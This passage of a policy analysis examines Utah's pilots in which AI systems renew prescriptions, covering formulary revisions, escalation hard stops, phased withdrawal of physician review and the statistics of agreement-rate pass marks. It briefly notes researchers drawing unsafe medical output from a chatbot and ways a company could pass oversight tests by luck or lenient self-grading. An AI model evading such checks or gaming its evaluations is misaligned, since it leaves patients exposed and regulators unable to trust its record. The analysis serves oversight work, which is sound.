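Doctronic proposed the formulary after its own clinical review. According to the Office's memorandum, several Utah-licensed physicians and pharmacists then examined it in coordination with the Division and recommended removing several more drugs that they considered riskier. The Office reports that those drugs were removed before the pilot began. The memorandum does not name the reviewers or the drugs. The state's reply to the Medical Board describes a review of the whole pilot, in which medical professionals suggested a large number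 of changes and the state adopted "many" of them.

This review evidently missed some issues. By April 2026, members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs still on the list, and the Office then took further clinical advice and proposed new rules for them. The board members could raise these questions just by reading the list, so if the Office had consulted them before signing, it could have settled most of the questions before Doctronic had any patients.

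The Office has since begun taking proposals to independent clinicians, a clinical advisory network and the Medical Board's working group on AI. Most applicants revise their proposals several times. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators for clinical and technical review.

### The revisions of May 2026

The memorandum set out the following changes:

- **Flecainide.** Doctronic should remove it, along with any other drug of the antiarrhythmic class. Flecainide was the only drug on the list with arrhythmia as its stated use.
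- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel.** Before each renewal, the AI should ask about signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, black stools, or blood in the urine. It should also ask about signs of a bleed in the brain, newly started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A single "yes" should send the case to a physician. The first supply should last only 30 days. The patient should see a physician at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the drug is still needed, and a physician should review the case twice a year after that. Doctronic should release the drug only if it has current laboratory results on file.
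- **Prednisone, methylprednisolone and similar steroids.** The AI should never renew a short course in which the dose tapers off. Patients who take prednisone long term should see a physician at day 60 and every three months afterwards, with a documented assessment of blood sugar, bone density and suppression of the adrenal glands.
- **Chlorthalidone.** This diuretic lowers blood pressure but can disturb the body's salts. Doctronic should have a basic metabolic panel, a blood test of kidney function and salts, on file within 30 days of the first renewal. The patient should see a physician at day 90.

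These safeguards are substantial. A question about black stools might reveal the bleeding ulcer that Alan Smith of the Medical Board had warned about. The safeguards would also change the service considerably for these drugs, since a patient on apixaban would need recent blood tests to get the drug and would have to see a physician after about three months.

The proposals closely follow the boards' complaints and do not extend to similar drugs. They omit ticagrelor, although it works much like clopidogrel and also causes bleeding. Hydrochlorothiazide, a diuretic closely related to chlorthalidone, appears in four entries on the formulary, but the Office proposed no blood test for it. A rule for each class of drug would have covered both drugs.

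The Office has adopted one of the proposals. In its published answers, it reports that flecainide is no longer on Doctronic's formulary. Neither is butalbital, which the memorandum had not mentioned. If nothing else has changed, 190 drugs remain.

There is less evidence on the other proposals. The same answers list changes to the contract but do not mention new rules for blood thinners, steroids or chlorthalidone. In slides for the Medical Board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* listed "One drug removed from formulary" and "Clarification of process on certain drugs" among its improvements to the pilot. The second item may well refer to the new questions and visits. But the slides do not specify which drugs or what process, and a clarified process could be much weaker than a requirement to have laboratory results before releasing a drug.

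### Is a renewal routine?

The Office says it authorised renewals first because the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state. On the pilot's page, it calls renewals "safe, routine requests". Doctronic argued in its proposal that a routine renewal is a "lower risk patient encounter" and should face lighter regulation.

The Office's memorandum gives the fullest defence of this view. Utah already allows a pharmacist to supply a drug without the prescriber's authorisation if the patient is currently taking it, the pharmacy has it on file and it is not a controlled substance. The pharmacist may dispense 30 days' worth or the quantity last supplied. Most states have some version of this rule. For years, telehealth clinicians have also renewed prescriptions for long-term drugs for patients they barely know. Delay also harms patients. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider,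 and one published estimate links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed.

In a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed, the Utah Medical Licensing Board objected that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses where necessary, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this, it wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". Public Citizen (2026) supported the letter and its call for a suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

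Some pharmacists have doubts too. Mohamed Jalloh said in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that a sudden event in a patient's life may mean a psychiatric drug needs adjusting, and that an AI is unlikely to cope with this. David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, pointed out that a patient's usual doctor would not learn of a renewal unless they looked for it. This could weaken care even if every renewal is correct. A clinic that receives a renewal request can ask the patient to come in for an overdue test first, but it loses that chance if Doctronic renews the prescription instead.

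The state replied to the Medical Board that the AI does reassess patients, by asking the questions required before each renewal. This answers part of the objection, since a busy clinician may ask fewer questions. But an AI that can only ask questions will not notice that a patient looks unwell.

The Office largely compares the AI with how busy clinics handle renewals, while the Medical Board compares it with how a careful doctor should handle them. The Office's comparison is the fairer test of whether patients will be worse off, but it rests on weak evidence. The Office concedes that precise national data on how closely clinicians examine each renewal "are limited", and that a pharmacist usually talks to the patient face to face and knows their prescription history. The estimate of 125,000 deaths covers people who forget their pills, cannot afford them or choose to stop, and a faster renewal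 helps few of them.

The answer also depends heavily on the drug. For an allergy tablet, the state is plainly right. For apixaban, the Office largely accepted the physicians' argument when it proposed regular visits and blood tests. The main disagreement is over drugs such as lisinopril, metformin and levothyroxine, which many people take for years without trouble while their doctors occasionally check their blood pressure or blood tests. The memorandum proposed no schedule of visits or tests for these three.

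## Hard stops that hand a case to a human

A formulary cannot identify a patient for whom an ordinary drug has become dangerous, so the agreements rely on escalation to a human. Some escalations follow from a hard stop, a finding that forces a handover whatever else the AI concludes. Others depend on the AI judging that a case is too complex for it. During pre-issuance review, a physician may still catch a case that the AI should have escalated. Once that review ends, a physician sees a case before the prescription reaches the pharmacy only if something triggers an escalation.

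### How a hard stop works

To renew sertraline, a common antidepressant, through Legion Health's AI, a patient must be stable, have a treatment plan with a licensed psychiatrist and have had no psychiatric hospitalization in the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. She then verifies her identity and prescription and answers "a few targeted questions" about how she is doing, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*.

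If a patient answers that she has thought about killing herself, the AI must stop and hand the case to a clinician. It must not weigh that answer against her good record of taking the drug or her lack of side effects. Nothing goes to the pharmacy unless the clinician decides to renew the prescription.

It is less clear how long the handoff takes. The Office promises "immediate review by a licensed clinician" on its page about the pilot, but TechRepublic reported that under the full agreement, urgent reviews should reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. That could mean one working day, or three if the hours are counted in eight-hour days. A patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening might wait until Monday or later just to enter the queue.

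Doctronic escalates cases to a Utah-licensed physician in its own network. Its contract provides for "immediate physician attention" in urgent cases but sets no deadline for the rest. Delays can cause medical harm, since a patient who suddenly stops an antidepressant can suffer withdrawal symptoms. Under Utah's emergency refill rule, a pharmacist can often supply the drug while the patient waits for the physician.

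Some failed checks do not lead to a clinician. If a patient's name does not match the label, Doctronic provides only a technical support address, whereas Legion's AI must escalate the case. In its published answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists identity mismatches among the triggers that send a case to a person "across the prescribing pilots", which is inconsistent with Doctronic's contract.

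### Fixed triggers and the AI's judgement

The Office's briefing on Legion lists five findings that force an immediate handover:

- Suicidal thoughts. Antidepressants carry a federal warning that they can increase such thoughts in children and young adults.
- Signs of mania, a state of abnormally high energy and poor judgement. In people with bipolar disorder, an antidepressant can set off an episode.
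- Severe adverse effects.
- Pregnancy. Legion's formulary includes paroxetine, whose label warns of heart defects in babies exposed to it early in pregnancy.
- A request for a human.

TechRepublic's account of the full agreement adds hypomania (a milder form of mania), worsening symptoms, and mismatches in identity or prescription.

Doctronic's contract has much looser wording. The AI must escalate when a case's complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when it detects conflicting information, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug. The contract does not state the thresholds or explain how the AI measures complexity. Only one clinical trigger, a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule in the Surescripts record, is as specific as Legion's.

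Doctronic's AI would very probably escalate a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, because the contract also covers cases that "raise safety concerns". The difference between the two companies' agreements matters most to an auditor. Legion has broken its agreement if its AI grants a renewal to a tester posing as a manic patient, whereas Doctronic can argue that the same case fell below its threshold.

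Even Legion's triggers require some judgement. Pregnancy is close to a yes-or-no question, but patients rarely report mania by name. A patient may write that she sleeps four hours a night and has never felt better, and the AI has to recognise this as a possible sign of mania. The agreement specifies what happens once the AI recognises mania, but it cannot guarantee that it will. Nolla Health's acne pilot has a similar limitation. The AI must block or escalate any case above an exact severity score, but it also has to assess the severity.

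There is also a good argument for leaving room for judgement, because a fixed list covers only the dangers foreseen when it was written. Someone who takes metformin for diabetes and has been vomiting for three days should speak to a clinician, but matches nothing on a short list of hard stops. Doctronic's formulary has about ten times as many drugs as the shortest formulary in the Utah pilots, so a complete list of triggers would be very long. But Doctronic could have added a short fixed list to its general wording.

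As a second check, Doctronic has another language model review every conversation for errors and warning signs. This may catch careless mistakes, but the second model also relies on judgement and reads the same conversation.

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that outside security researchers got unsafe medical output from Doctronic's public chatbot, but noted that Utah's renewal system has some separate safeguards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The second claim is stronger because those hard stops depend on a list rather than on the AI's judgement.

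The Office has since proposed fixed triggers for some of Doctronic's riskier drugs. In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, a single "yes" to the bleeding questions for patients on blood thinners would send the case to a physician, so the AI could not decide that a patient's bruises were probably harmless.

These triggers are all signs of danger, so a patient who has recovered from depression, feels fine and no longer needs the drug would set off none of Legion's hard stops. PYMNTS reported that Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, warned of an "epidemic of over-treatment", in which patients stay on psychiatric drugs longer than necessary.

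### Triggers that patients and pharmacists can pull

A patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and Doctronic must show this option throughout its interface. According to the Office, patients in every active pilot can also request a free telehealth consultation with a physician at any hour. These options help patients who suspect that something is wrong, but someone becoming manic may feel better than she has in years and see no reason to ask for help.

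Pharmacists can send back any AI-generated renewal, and every company must give them a direct line to a licensed professional it employs. David Nau, the pharmacy professor, told Drug Topics that pharmacists know about all the medications dispensed to a patient. A pharmacist who notices a new prescription for lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, might well question a renewal of sertraline. However, the Office designs the pilots "to change as little as possible" about how pharmacists work. This makes the pilots easier for pharmacies to accept, but it also gives pharmacists no extra time to look for problems.

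The patient's usual doctor cannot trigger a hard stop. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told the Medical Board in March that individual physicians could not opt out of the programme because the choice belongs to the patient. Boyd's position is reasonable, since patients do not need their doctor's permission to visit another clinic, but the usual doctor is the person most likely to know why a renewal would be a mistake. The verification process gives Doctronic the original prescriber's details, which it can pass to a pharmacist on request. Doctronic could also use them to notify the prescriber, but its contract does not require this.

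### A diagnosis that never reaches the AI

A trigger can fire only on information the system receives. Doctronic's AI has the patient's answers, a photograph of the label and the Surescripts record, which shows what pharmacies have dispensed. It does not routinely have the clinic's record, which contains diagnoses, test results and the doctor's plans.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has taken sertraline for depression for three years. In March she barely sleeps for a week and spends her savings, and her psychiatrist diagnoses bipolar disorder. He tells her to come off sertraline and books an appointment to discuss other treatment. He enters all this in the clinic's record but writes no new prescription. The dispensing record still shows only sertraline, last supplied in February.

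She doubts the diagnosis and misses the appointment. In April she asks Doctronic for a renewal. Her identity and label match, and Surescripts has no newer prescription. She tells the AI that she takes sertraline for depression, that it works very well, and that she has no side effects or new conditions. Nothing she says conflicts with the information available to the AI, so it approves a 90-day supply of sertraline, which could set off another manic episode.

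Legion's mania trigger would help only if the patient still had symptoms and described them. If her psychiatrist had prescribed lithium and she had collected it, the dispensing record would have given the AI a clue.

Physician review before issuance might not help either. The physician can ask for more information, but the answers of a patient who seems stable give little reason to do so, so the physician would agree with the AI and both would be wrong. This is why the American College of Physicians wrote that evaluations should test whether the system misses "clinically significant issues", as well as whether it reaches the same result as a clinician.

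The Office acknowledged this danger in its memorandum. It gave the example of a patient taking an SSRI, the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline, whose clinic record might show a new bipolar diagnosis that the patient might not mention. It also warned that a prescription may still look active in dispensing data after a doctor has stopped the drug.

One remedy is a rule that stops a renewal when information is missing, as the Office proposed for blood thinners. A patient without current lab results on file could not renew the drug just by giving reassuring answers to every question.

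### Should Doctronic need the clinic's record?

The Office's main purpose in the memorandum was to decide whether Doctronic should need access to the electronic record held by a patient's ordinary, in-person clinic. It set out three options:

- Option A, a hard requirement. Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician. After the appointment, Doctronic would keep a record of its own.
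- Option B, a soft requirement. On the patient's first or second visit to the platform, Doctronic would have to recommend retrieving the record or booking the free appointment. A patient who declined could still get the renewal, but Doctronic would record the reason.
- Option C, no change.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended Option B. It argued first that Option A would add little safety, because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most and physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The Office's own memorandum undermines the point about the formulary, because it listed useful information that a clinic's record might hold for statins, metformin and SSRIs, all of which are on the formulary. Physician review is also a weak reason for a lasting rule, since the pilot's plan is to end advance review of renewals.

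The Office also argued that a hard requirement would hold the AI to a standard that other prescribers do not meet. Around 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records by 2021, but their systems often fail to share information. Emergency doctors, telehealth clinicians and pharmacists regularly supply drugs without a full history.

The Office itself acknowledged that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may remember them, while an AI exchanging text messages can do neither, and it called the comparison "not a complete defense" of Doctronic's model. The comparison with telehealth is stronger, because a remote clinician who has never met the patient may know little more than the AI, though on a video call the clinician can see and hear the patient.

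The third reason was the value of the data. Under Option B, the state would learn why patients decline to share their records and could study the renewals that followed. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, doubts that the pilot will produce reliable data, and told KUER that Utah could end up with both poor data and harmed patients. Knowing why patients decline would also not show what dangers their records would have revealed. To measure those, Doctronic's physicians could decide each consenting patient's case first without the record and then with it, and count how often the decision changed. The Office did not propose such a test.

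Access to care is the best argument for Option B. About 10% to 25% of American adults have no primary care provider, depending on the estimate, and many of them have no current record to retrieve. A hard requirement could exclude some of the patients the pilot is supposed to help. But under Option A they could have the free appointment instead, so the requirement would exclude only patients who could not or would not use either route.

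Another weakness of Option B is that the woman with the new bipolar diagnosis has an obvious reason not to share her record and could also decline the appointment. Doctronic could wait until a patient's second visit to ask, so her first 90-day renewal might go out before then. Option A might not protect her either, since she could choose the appointment and not mention the diagnosis.

In its slides for the Medical Board, Utah listed "Improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among its enhancements to the pilot. This suggests that the state adopted some form of Option B, but the Office's published answers about changes to Doctronic's contract do not mention it.

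### Missed and needless escalations

An AI can miss an escalation by renewing a prescription when a clinician should have seen the case first. It can also escalate needlessly by handing over a case that a clinician would have approved. Making the AI more cautious reduces missed escalations but increases needless ones.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 1,000 patients request renewals and 50 of them need a clinician. Forty of the 50 would reveal the problem in their answers. The other ten have a problem that only the clinic's record shows, so they look routine to the AI. A cautious AI catches 39 of the 40 but also escalates 30% of the cases that look routine. A moderate AI catches 36 and escalates 10%, and a lenient one catches 30 and escalates 2%. In the last row, the moderate AI can also see the clinic's records, and it catches 45 of the 50.

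| Setting | Correct escalations | Missed escalations | Needless escalations | Total sent to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 42 | 8 | 285 | 327 |
| Moderate | 37 | 13 | 95 | 132 |
| Lenient | 30 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Moderate, with clinic records | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 |

The cautious AI misses only eight cases, but it sends clinicians almost two and a half times as many cases as the moderate one. Some patients run out of their drugs while they wait. Since 87% of the cases don't need their review, clinicians may start approving them without much thought. Despite its caution, the AI still misses seven of the ten hidden problems and catches the other three only by luck. Giving the moderate AI the clinic's records reduces missed escalations more than making it cautious does, and creates far less work for clinicians.

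Missed escalations usually do more harm than needless ones, so it makes sense to start with a cautious system. The Office told the Medical Board that Doctronic's system was generally overcautious, "which is good". But after physicians judged some of the early escalations overly cautious, Adam Oskowitz of Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This would be an improvement if the AI got better at telling safe cases from dangerous ones. If Doctronic only made the AI less cautious, the system would move from the first row of the table towards the third. Needless escalations would fall in either case, so the Office would also have to check the renewals that the AI approved for missed escalations.

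Doctronic charges $4 a renewal, and a few minutes of a physician's time could easily cost it more than that. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's statement that its agreements ensure "a company gains nothing by escalating less". The Office's contract with Doctronic also lists the AI's approval rate as its first benchmark, with no indication of whether a high rate is good or bad.

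If Doctronic learns that a renewal has harmed a patient's health, it must report the harm. It does not have to report a missed escalation that causes no harm, though the case may appear in the monthly figures as a disagreement if a physician reviews it. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, defines an adverse event more broadly. It includes a "failure to escalate care" that creates a serious risk of harm, even if the patient is unharmed.

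## Stages of release tied to agreement with physicians

When a prescribing pilot starts, a physician checks every renewal the AI approves. The company then withdraws this check in stages, based mainly on the agreement rate, which is the share of reviewed cases in which a physician reaches the same decision as the AI.

### Doctronic's three phases

Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic divides the pilot into three phases:

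- In phase one, physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter, and the company reviews the system's performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

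In the first two phases, reviewers assess whether the decision was clinically appropriate, how accurately the AI took the medication history, and how well it screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms. A physician could approve of a renewal and still find that the AI had skipped an important question. The contract does not specify whether this counts as agreement.

In phase one, a physician who spots a mistake can stop the prescription, but in phase two the patient may already be taking the drug, in which case the physician can only limit the damage. The contract sets no deadline for phase-two reviews. The state told the Medical Board that they must happen "soon after" the prescription goes out, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

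Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) cites a warning from medical scholars that under designs like this, human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". This fairly describes phase three, when at least 90% of renewals would go out without physician review. But Utah can learn whether the AI is safe without that review only by removing it at some point, so the question is how much evidence the state should require first.

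Doctronic's contract lists the agreement rate as a benchmark from phase one onwards but gives no figure that the company must reach. The state's letter to the Medical Board required "consistent safety" before phase two, also without a number. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its published answers that a clinical AI tool typically has to meet a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Because Doctronic's contract has no such number, the Office itself has to judge whether the AI has done well enough.

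This discretion lets the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy take into account how serious each disagreement was, but it also means that neither the company nor outsiders can tell in advance what would count as failure. In its guidance to applicants, the Office expects companies to publish the date of each change of phase and the benchmark results that triggered it. If Doctronic does so, readers will at least be able to estimate afterwards what standard the Office applied.

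### 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

Accounts of phase one differ on how long it lasts. The signed contract refers to the first 250 patients, while Drug Topics reported the first 250 requests. The law firms Dinsmore and Sheppard Mullin describe a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class.

The Office's published answers explain most of the discrepancy. The pilot was originally due to advance once pharmacies had filled 250 prescriptions in total. Under a later change to the contract, each medication group advances separately once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group, though the Office must still approve the move. The law firms' version matches the terms now in force, and the contract signed in October 2025 contains the original threshold.

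This change makes phase one much longer. Schedule C sorts Doctronic's drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs, women's health, and mental health and brain health. If the medication groups match these classes, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. The groups will also advance at different speeds. Blood-pressure drugs and statins could reach 250 prescriptions quickly, while the class for anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs has only a few entries and could stay in phase one much longer. That delay would be useful because these are some of the riskiest drugs on the list.

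The unit of counting has changed too. A patient who renews three drugs accounts for three prescriptions, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 people. Pharmacies never fill renewals that physicians have blocked, so the Office has to calculate the agreement rate over all the decisions that physicians reviewed. Counting only filled prescriptions would leave out the AI's most important mistakes.

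After phase one, the contract requires a second phase in which physicians review all the decisions for 1,000 patients. Dinsmore omits this phase and says that random sampling of about 10% of prescriptions comes next. The state's letter of April 2026 still included phase two, and the Office has announced no change to it. The 10% figure probably refers to phase three, where it is the top of the contract's range. It is unclear whether the 1,000-patient requirement in phase two now also applies to each medication group.

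### The pass marks for Legion and Nolla

Legion Health's agreement, signed a few months after Doctronic's, does set thresholds for agreement with physicians. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's briefing, Legion's AI must exceed 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and 99% on the next 1,000.

| Pilot | Review before the prescription goes out | Review of every case afterwards | Later sampling | Pass mark |
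|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | No figure |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly random sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | Weekly sample | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

The patient numbers for Nolla come from ASCO AI in Oncology, and the pass mark comes from the Office's published answers, which describe the stages of its care pathway pilots in general. The two accounts differ on several details. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving each prescription in the first stage, while the Office requires two independent Utah-licensed physicians. Second-stage reviews are daily in one account and weekly in the other. For the third stage, the Office specifies a monthly audit of at least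 10% of cases, plus an immediate review of every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

August AI's stages are less specific. The Office's general description of its refill pilots applies to the company. A physician reviews each renewal at first, and the AI may send renewals directly to a pharmacist only after it has met the benchmarks in its agreement.

Nolla's pass mark is lower than Legion's, although its AI has more authority. The lower mark is understandable because two good dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face, whereas a renewal is close to a yes-or-no decision. The likely harm from the wrong cream is also small. For more serious errors, the Office has added an absolute condition, under which a single missed hard stop should keep Nolla in the first stage.

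### How hard is it to pass?

Legion's AI must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. On the next 1,000 requests, it is allowed at most nine.

However, the rate in a sample can differ from the true rate by luck. The true disagreement rate here means the share of cases in which physicians would disagree with the AI if they reviewed an enormous number of them. If this rate is p, and one case does not affect another, the chance of passing the first test is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 disagreements:

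P(pass) = Σ C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k), for k = 0 to 4

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 cases are disagreements. The same formula, with 1,000 cases and up to nine disagreements, gives the chance of passing the second test.

| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the first test | Chance of passing the second test | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
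| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

The first test reliably screens out an AI that physicians would overrule in 4% of cases. An AI that they would overrule in 2% of cases falls just short of Legion's standard but would still pass almost half the time, because a sample of 250 is too small to distinguish 98% agreement from 99%.

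The second test is much harder to pass because the sample is four times as large and the pass mark is higher. Only about one in 200 systems with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass. But Legion runs this test on real patients whose prescriptions have already gone out. On average, an AI with a 2% rate would reach its tenth disagreement, which guarantees failure, after about 500 renewals. If physicians reviewed cases daily and Legion stopped at that point, about ten patients would have received a renewal decision that a physician disputed, compared with about 20 if physicians reviewed all 1,000 cases at the end.

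A fairly good system can also fail the tests. An AI with a true rate of 1% has an 11% chance of failing the first test and a 54% chance of failing the second. This is acceptable because physicians keep checking the AI's decisions if it fails.

Nolla's test is looser. If the 95% pass mark applies to one decision for each of its first 100 patients, it allows five disagreements. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 5% would have a 62% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 10% would have a 6% chance. The Office's published answers refer to "hundreds of cases", and a larger sample would make the test more reliable.

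### No harm in 250 cases

Serious harm should be much rarer than disagreement, so a pilot may well report none. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how reassuring this is. If an event has not occurred in n cases, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3 divided by n.

The rule comes from the chance of seeing no harm in n cases, which is (1 − p)^n if the true rate of harm is p. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a record of no harm is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

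If no harm is recorded in 250 renewals, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. Over 1,000 renewals, that limit falls to about 0.3%, or one in 333. Even 0.3% would be alarming for a routine service that could handle many thousands of renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot would need many more cases to show this.

The evidence from phase one is weaker than the rule suggests, because physicians can block a dangerous renewal before anyone takes the drug. The absence of harm is therefore evidence about the safety of the AI and the physician together, but only weak evidence about the AI alone. A more useful measure would be the number of renewals that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped them.

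In phase two the AI acts first, but harm may take weeks to appear, and Doctronic must report only the adverse outcomes it "becomes aware" of. A patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company that renewed the prescription.

The same arithmetic also weakens the rule that Nolla's AI must miss no hard stops. The strength of that test depends on how many patients in the sample had a hard stop. Suppose that 20 were pregnant, under 18 or otherwise ineligible, and the AI caught all 20. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. With only five such patients, a perfect score would be very weak evidence. The Office could fix this at low cost by having testers pose as ineligible patients, which would provide as many hard stops as it wanted without putting anyone at risk.

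### Whose disagreement counts?

An agreement rate depends on the physician as well as the AI. Doctronic's contract requires reviewers to be licensed but does not require them to be independent of the company, and it calls for observations from Doctronic's "in-house licensed physicians". These physicians have a professional duty to object to a bad renewal, but their employer needs a high agreement rate before it can stop paying them to check every renewal.

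The Office requires two "independent" physicians for Nolla, which sounds stricter, but it is unclear whether they must be independent of the company or only of each other. ASCO AI in Oncology names Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, as part of the physician team overseeing the pilot.

Even a fully independent doctor may agree too readily. People who see a computer's recommendation before deciding for themselves tend to accept it, which psychologists call automation bias. Doctronic's contract does not require physicians to reach their own decision before they see the AI's. Such a requirement would make reviews take longer, but it would make the agreement rate much more meaningful.

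Physicians also disagree with one another, and none of the pass marks allows for this. If two careful Utah doctors reviewing the same renewals disagreed in 3% of cases, an AI that matched each doctor as well as they matched each other would have only a 13% chance of passing Legion's first test. If an AI agreed with doctors much more often than they agreed with each other, an auditor might suspect that the reviewers were deferring to it. The Office therefore asks in its guidance for a measured rate of disagreement between humans. Nolla's pilot could provide this rate at no extra cost if both physicians review every case separately.

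### Do all disagreements weigh the same?

Under Legion's pass marks, as the Office's briefing states them, every disagreement counts equally. An AI that wrongly approved four renewals for patients with signs of mania would pass the first test with 98.4%. An AI that instead escalated five patients whom a physician would have approved would be safer, but it would fail with exactly 98%.

Doctronic's contract already contains part of the remedy. The company must report separate agreement rates for the requests its AI approved and those it denied. The first rate matters more for safety because it shows how often the AI approved something a physician would not have. When an AI denies many requests, wrongful approvals can be a much larger share of its approvals than of all its decisions. If it approves 100 requests and denies 150, four wrongful approvals are 4% of its approvals but only 1.6% of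 all its decisions.

Doctronic's disagreements with physicians undergo a further review for risk. The Division describes the method as "an established academic scoring procedure". On its page about the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists the grades Doctronic used in its first two monthly reports, which ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Grading the risk is better than reporting only a percentage, because a regulator can treat a disagreement over a 60-day or 90-day supply differently from one over a bleeding patient.

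Doctronic provides the analysis itself, which is a weakness because a company that grades its own errors can rate them as less serious without changing the agreement rate. The contract attaches no consequence to any grade, so it is unclear whether one severe disagreement would keep a medication group in phase one. The rule for Nolla's hard stops is more useful because it lists the unacceptable errors and permits none of them. Legion could have a similar rule for suicidal thoughts, mania and pregnancy alongside its 98% threshold.

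### Can a company try again?

The Office says that a missed benchmark "stops the advance" but doesn't say what happens next. The company presumably improves its AI and tries again, which is sensible if the improvement is real. But if the AI is unchanged, each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 2% has a 44% chance of passing Legion's first test in one attempt, a 68% chance of passing at least once in two attempts, and an 82% chance in three.

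A company could pass even more easily if it were allowed to keep adding cases until its running agreement rate happened to rise above 98%. The usual protection is to fix the number of cases beforehand, restart the count after a failure, and publish every attempt. A regulator could also require a higher agreement rate or a larger sample on the second attempt.

The parties can also change the tests. Under Doctronic's contract, the director of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may amend the company's proposal in writing after consulting the Division. Moving from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group made the conditions stricter, but the same power could make them looser. The Office's contract with Nolla requires all the parties to sign any amendment to the proposal. This protects the public from the Office quietly loosening the stages on its own, but the Office also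 needs Nolla's consent to make them stricter, unless it is willing to end the pilot.

The rules for returning to an earlier stage are less well defined. According to the Office, a severe adverse event in the care pathway pilots must return the platform to full physician review. Doctronic's three-phase plan has no rule that automatically restores earlier checks. If its agreement rate dropped to 90% in phase three, the Office could demand changes or terminate the contract.

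### Weak results hidden in a good average

An overall agreement rate can hide poor performance on a small group of drugs. Suppose 10 of 250 renewals are for blood thinners and the other 240 are for common, safer drugs. Physicians disagree with the AI on three of the blood thinner renewals and one of the others. The overall agreement rate is 98.4%, which would satisfy a pass mark like Legion's, but the rate for blood thinners is only 70%.

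Under Doctronic's original contract, a good record on statins could help blood thinners qualify for the next stage of release. Separating medications into groups solves much of this problem, because blood thinners now need 250 prescriptions of their own.

But the groups may still be too broad. If they follow Schedule C, the "Inflammation/Pain" class also includes steroids such as prednisone. The first 250 prescriptions in that class could be almost entirely for hay fever tablets and asthma inhalers, and the AI could then renew prednisone without a physician's advance approval. The mental health class combines antidepressants with melatonin and dementia drugs. Even the class for anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs includes aspirin.

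Legion's formulary is much narrower, so an average agreement rate masks less variation between drugs. Still, most of its 250 requests could be for one popular antidepressant, with only a few for paroxetine, the drug with the pregnancy warning.

The Office could require a minimum number of reviewed cases for each of the riskier drugs, but this would be slow. By the rule of three, 30 renewals of apixaban without a serious disagreement would still be consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%, and some of Doctronic's 190 or so drugs may not get 30 requests in a year. For a drug that is both dangerous and rarely requested, it would be simpler to keep having a physician check every renewal throughout the pilot.

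## What the first results show

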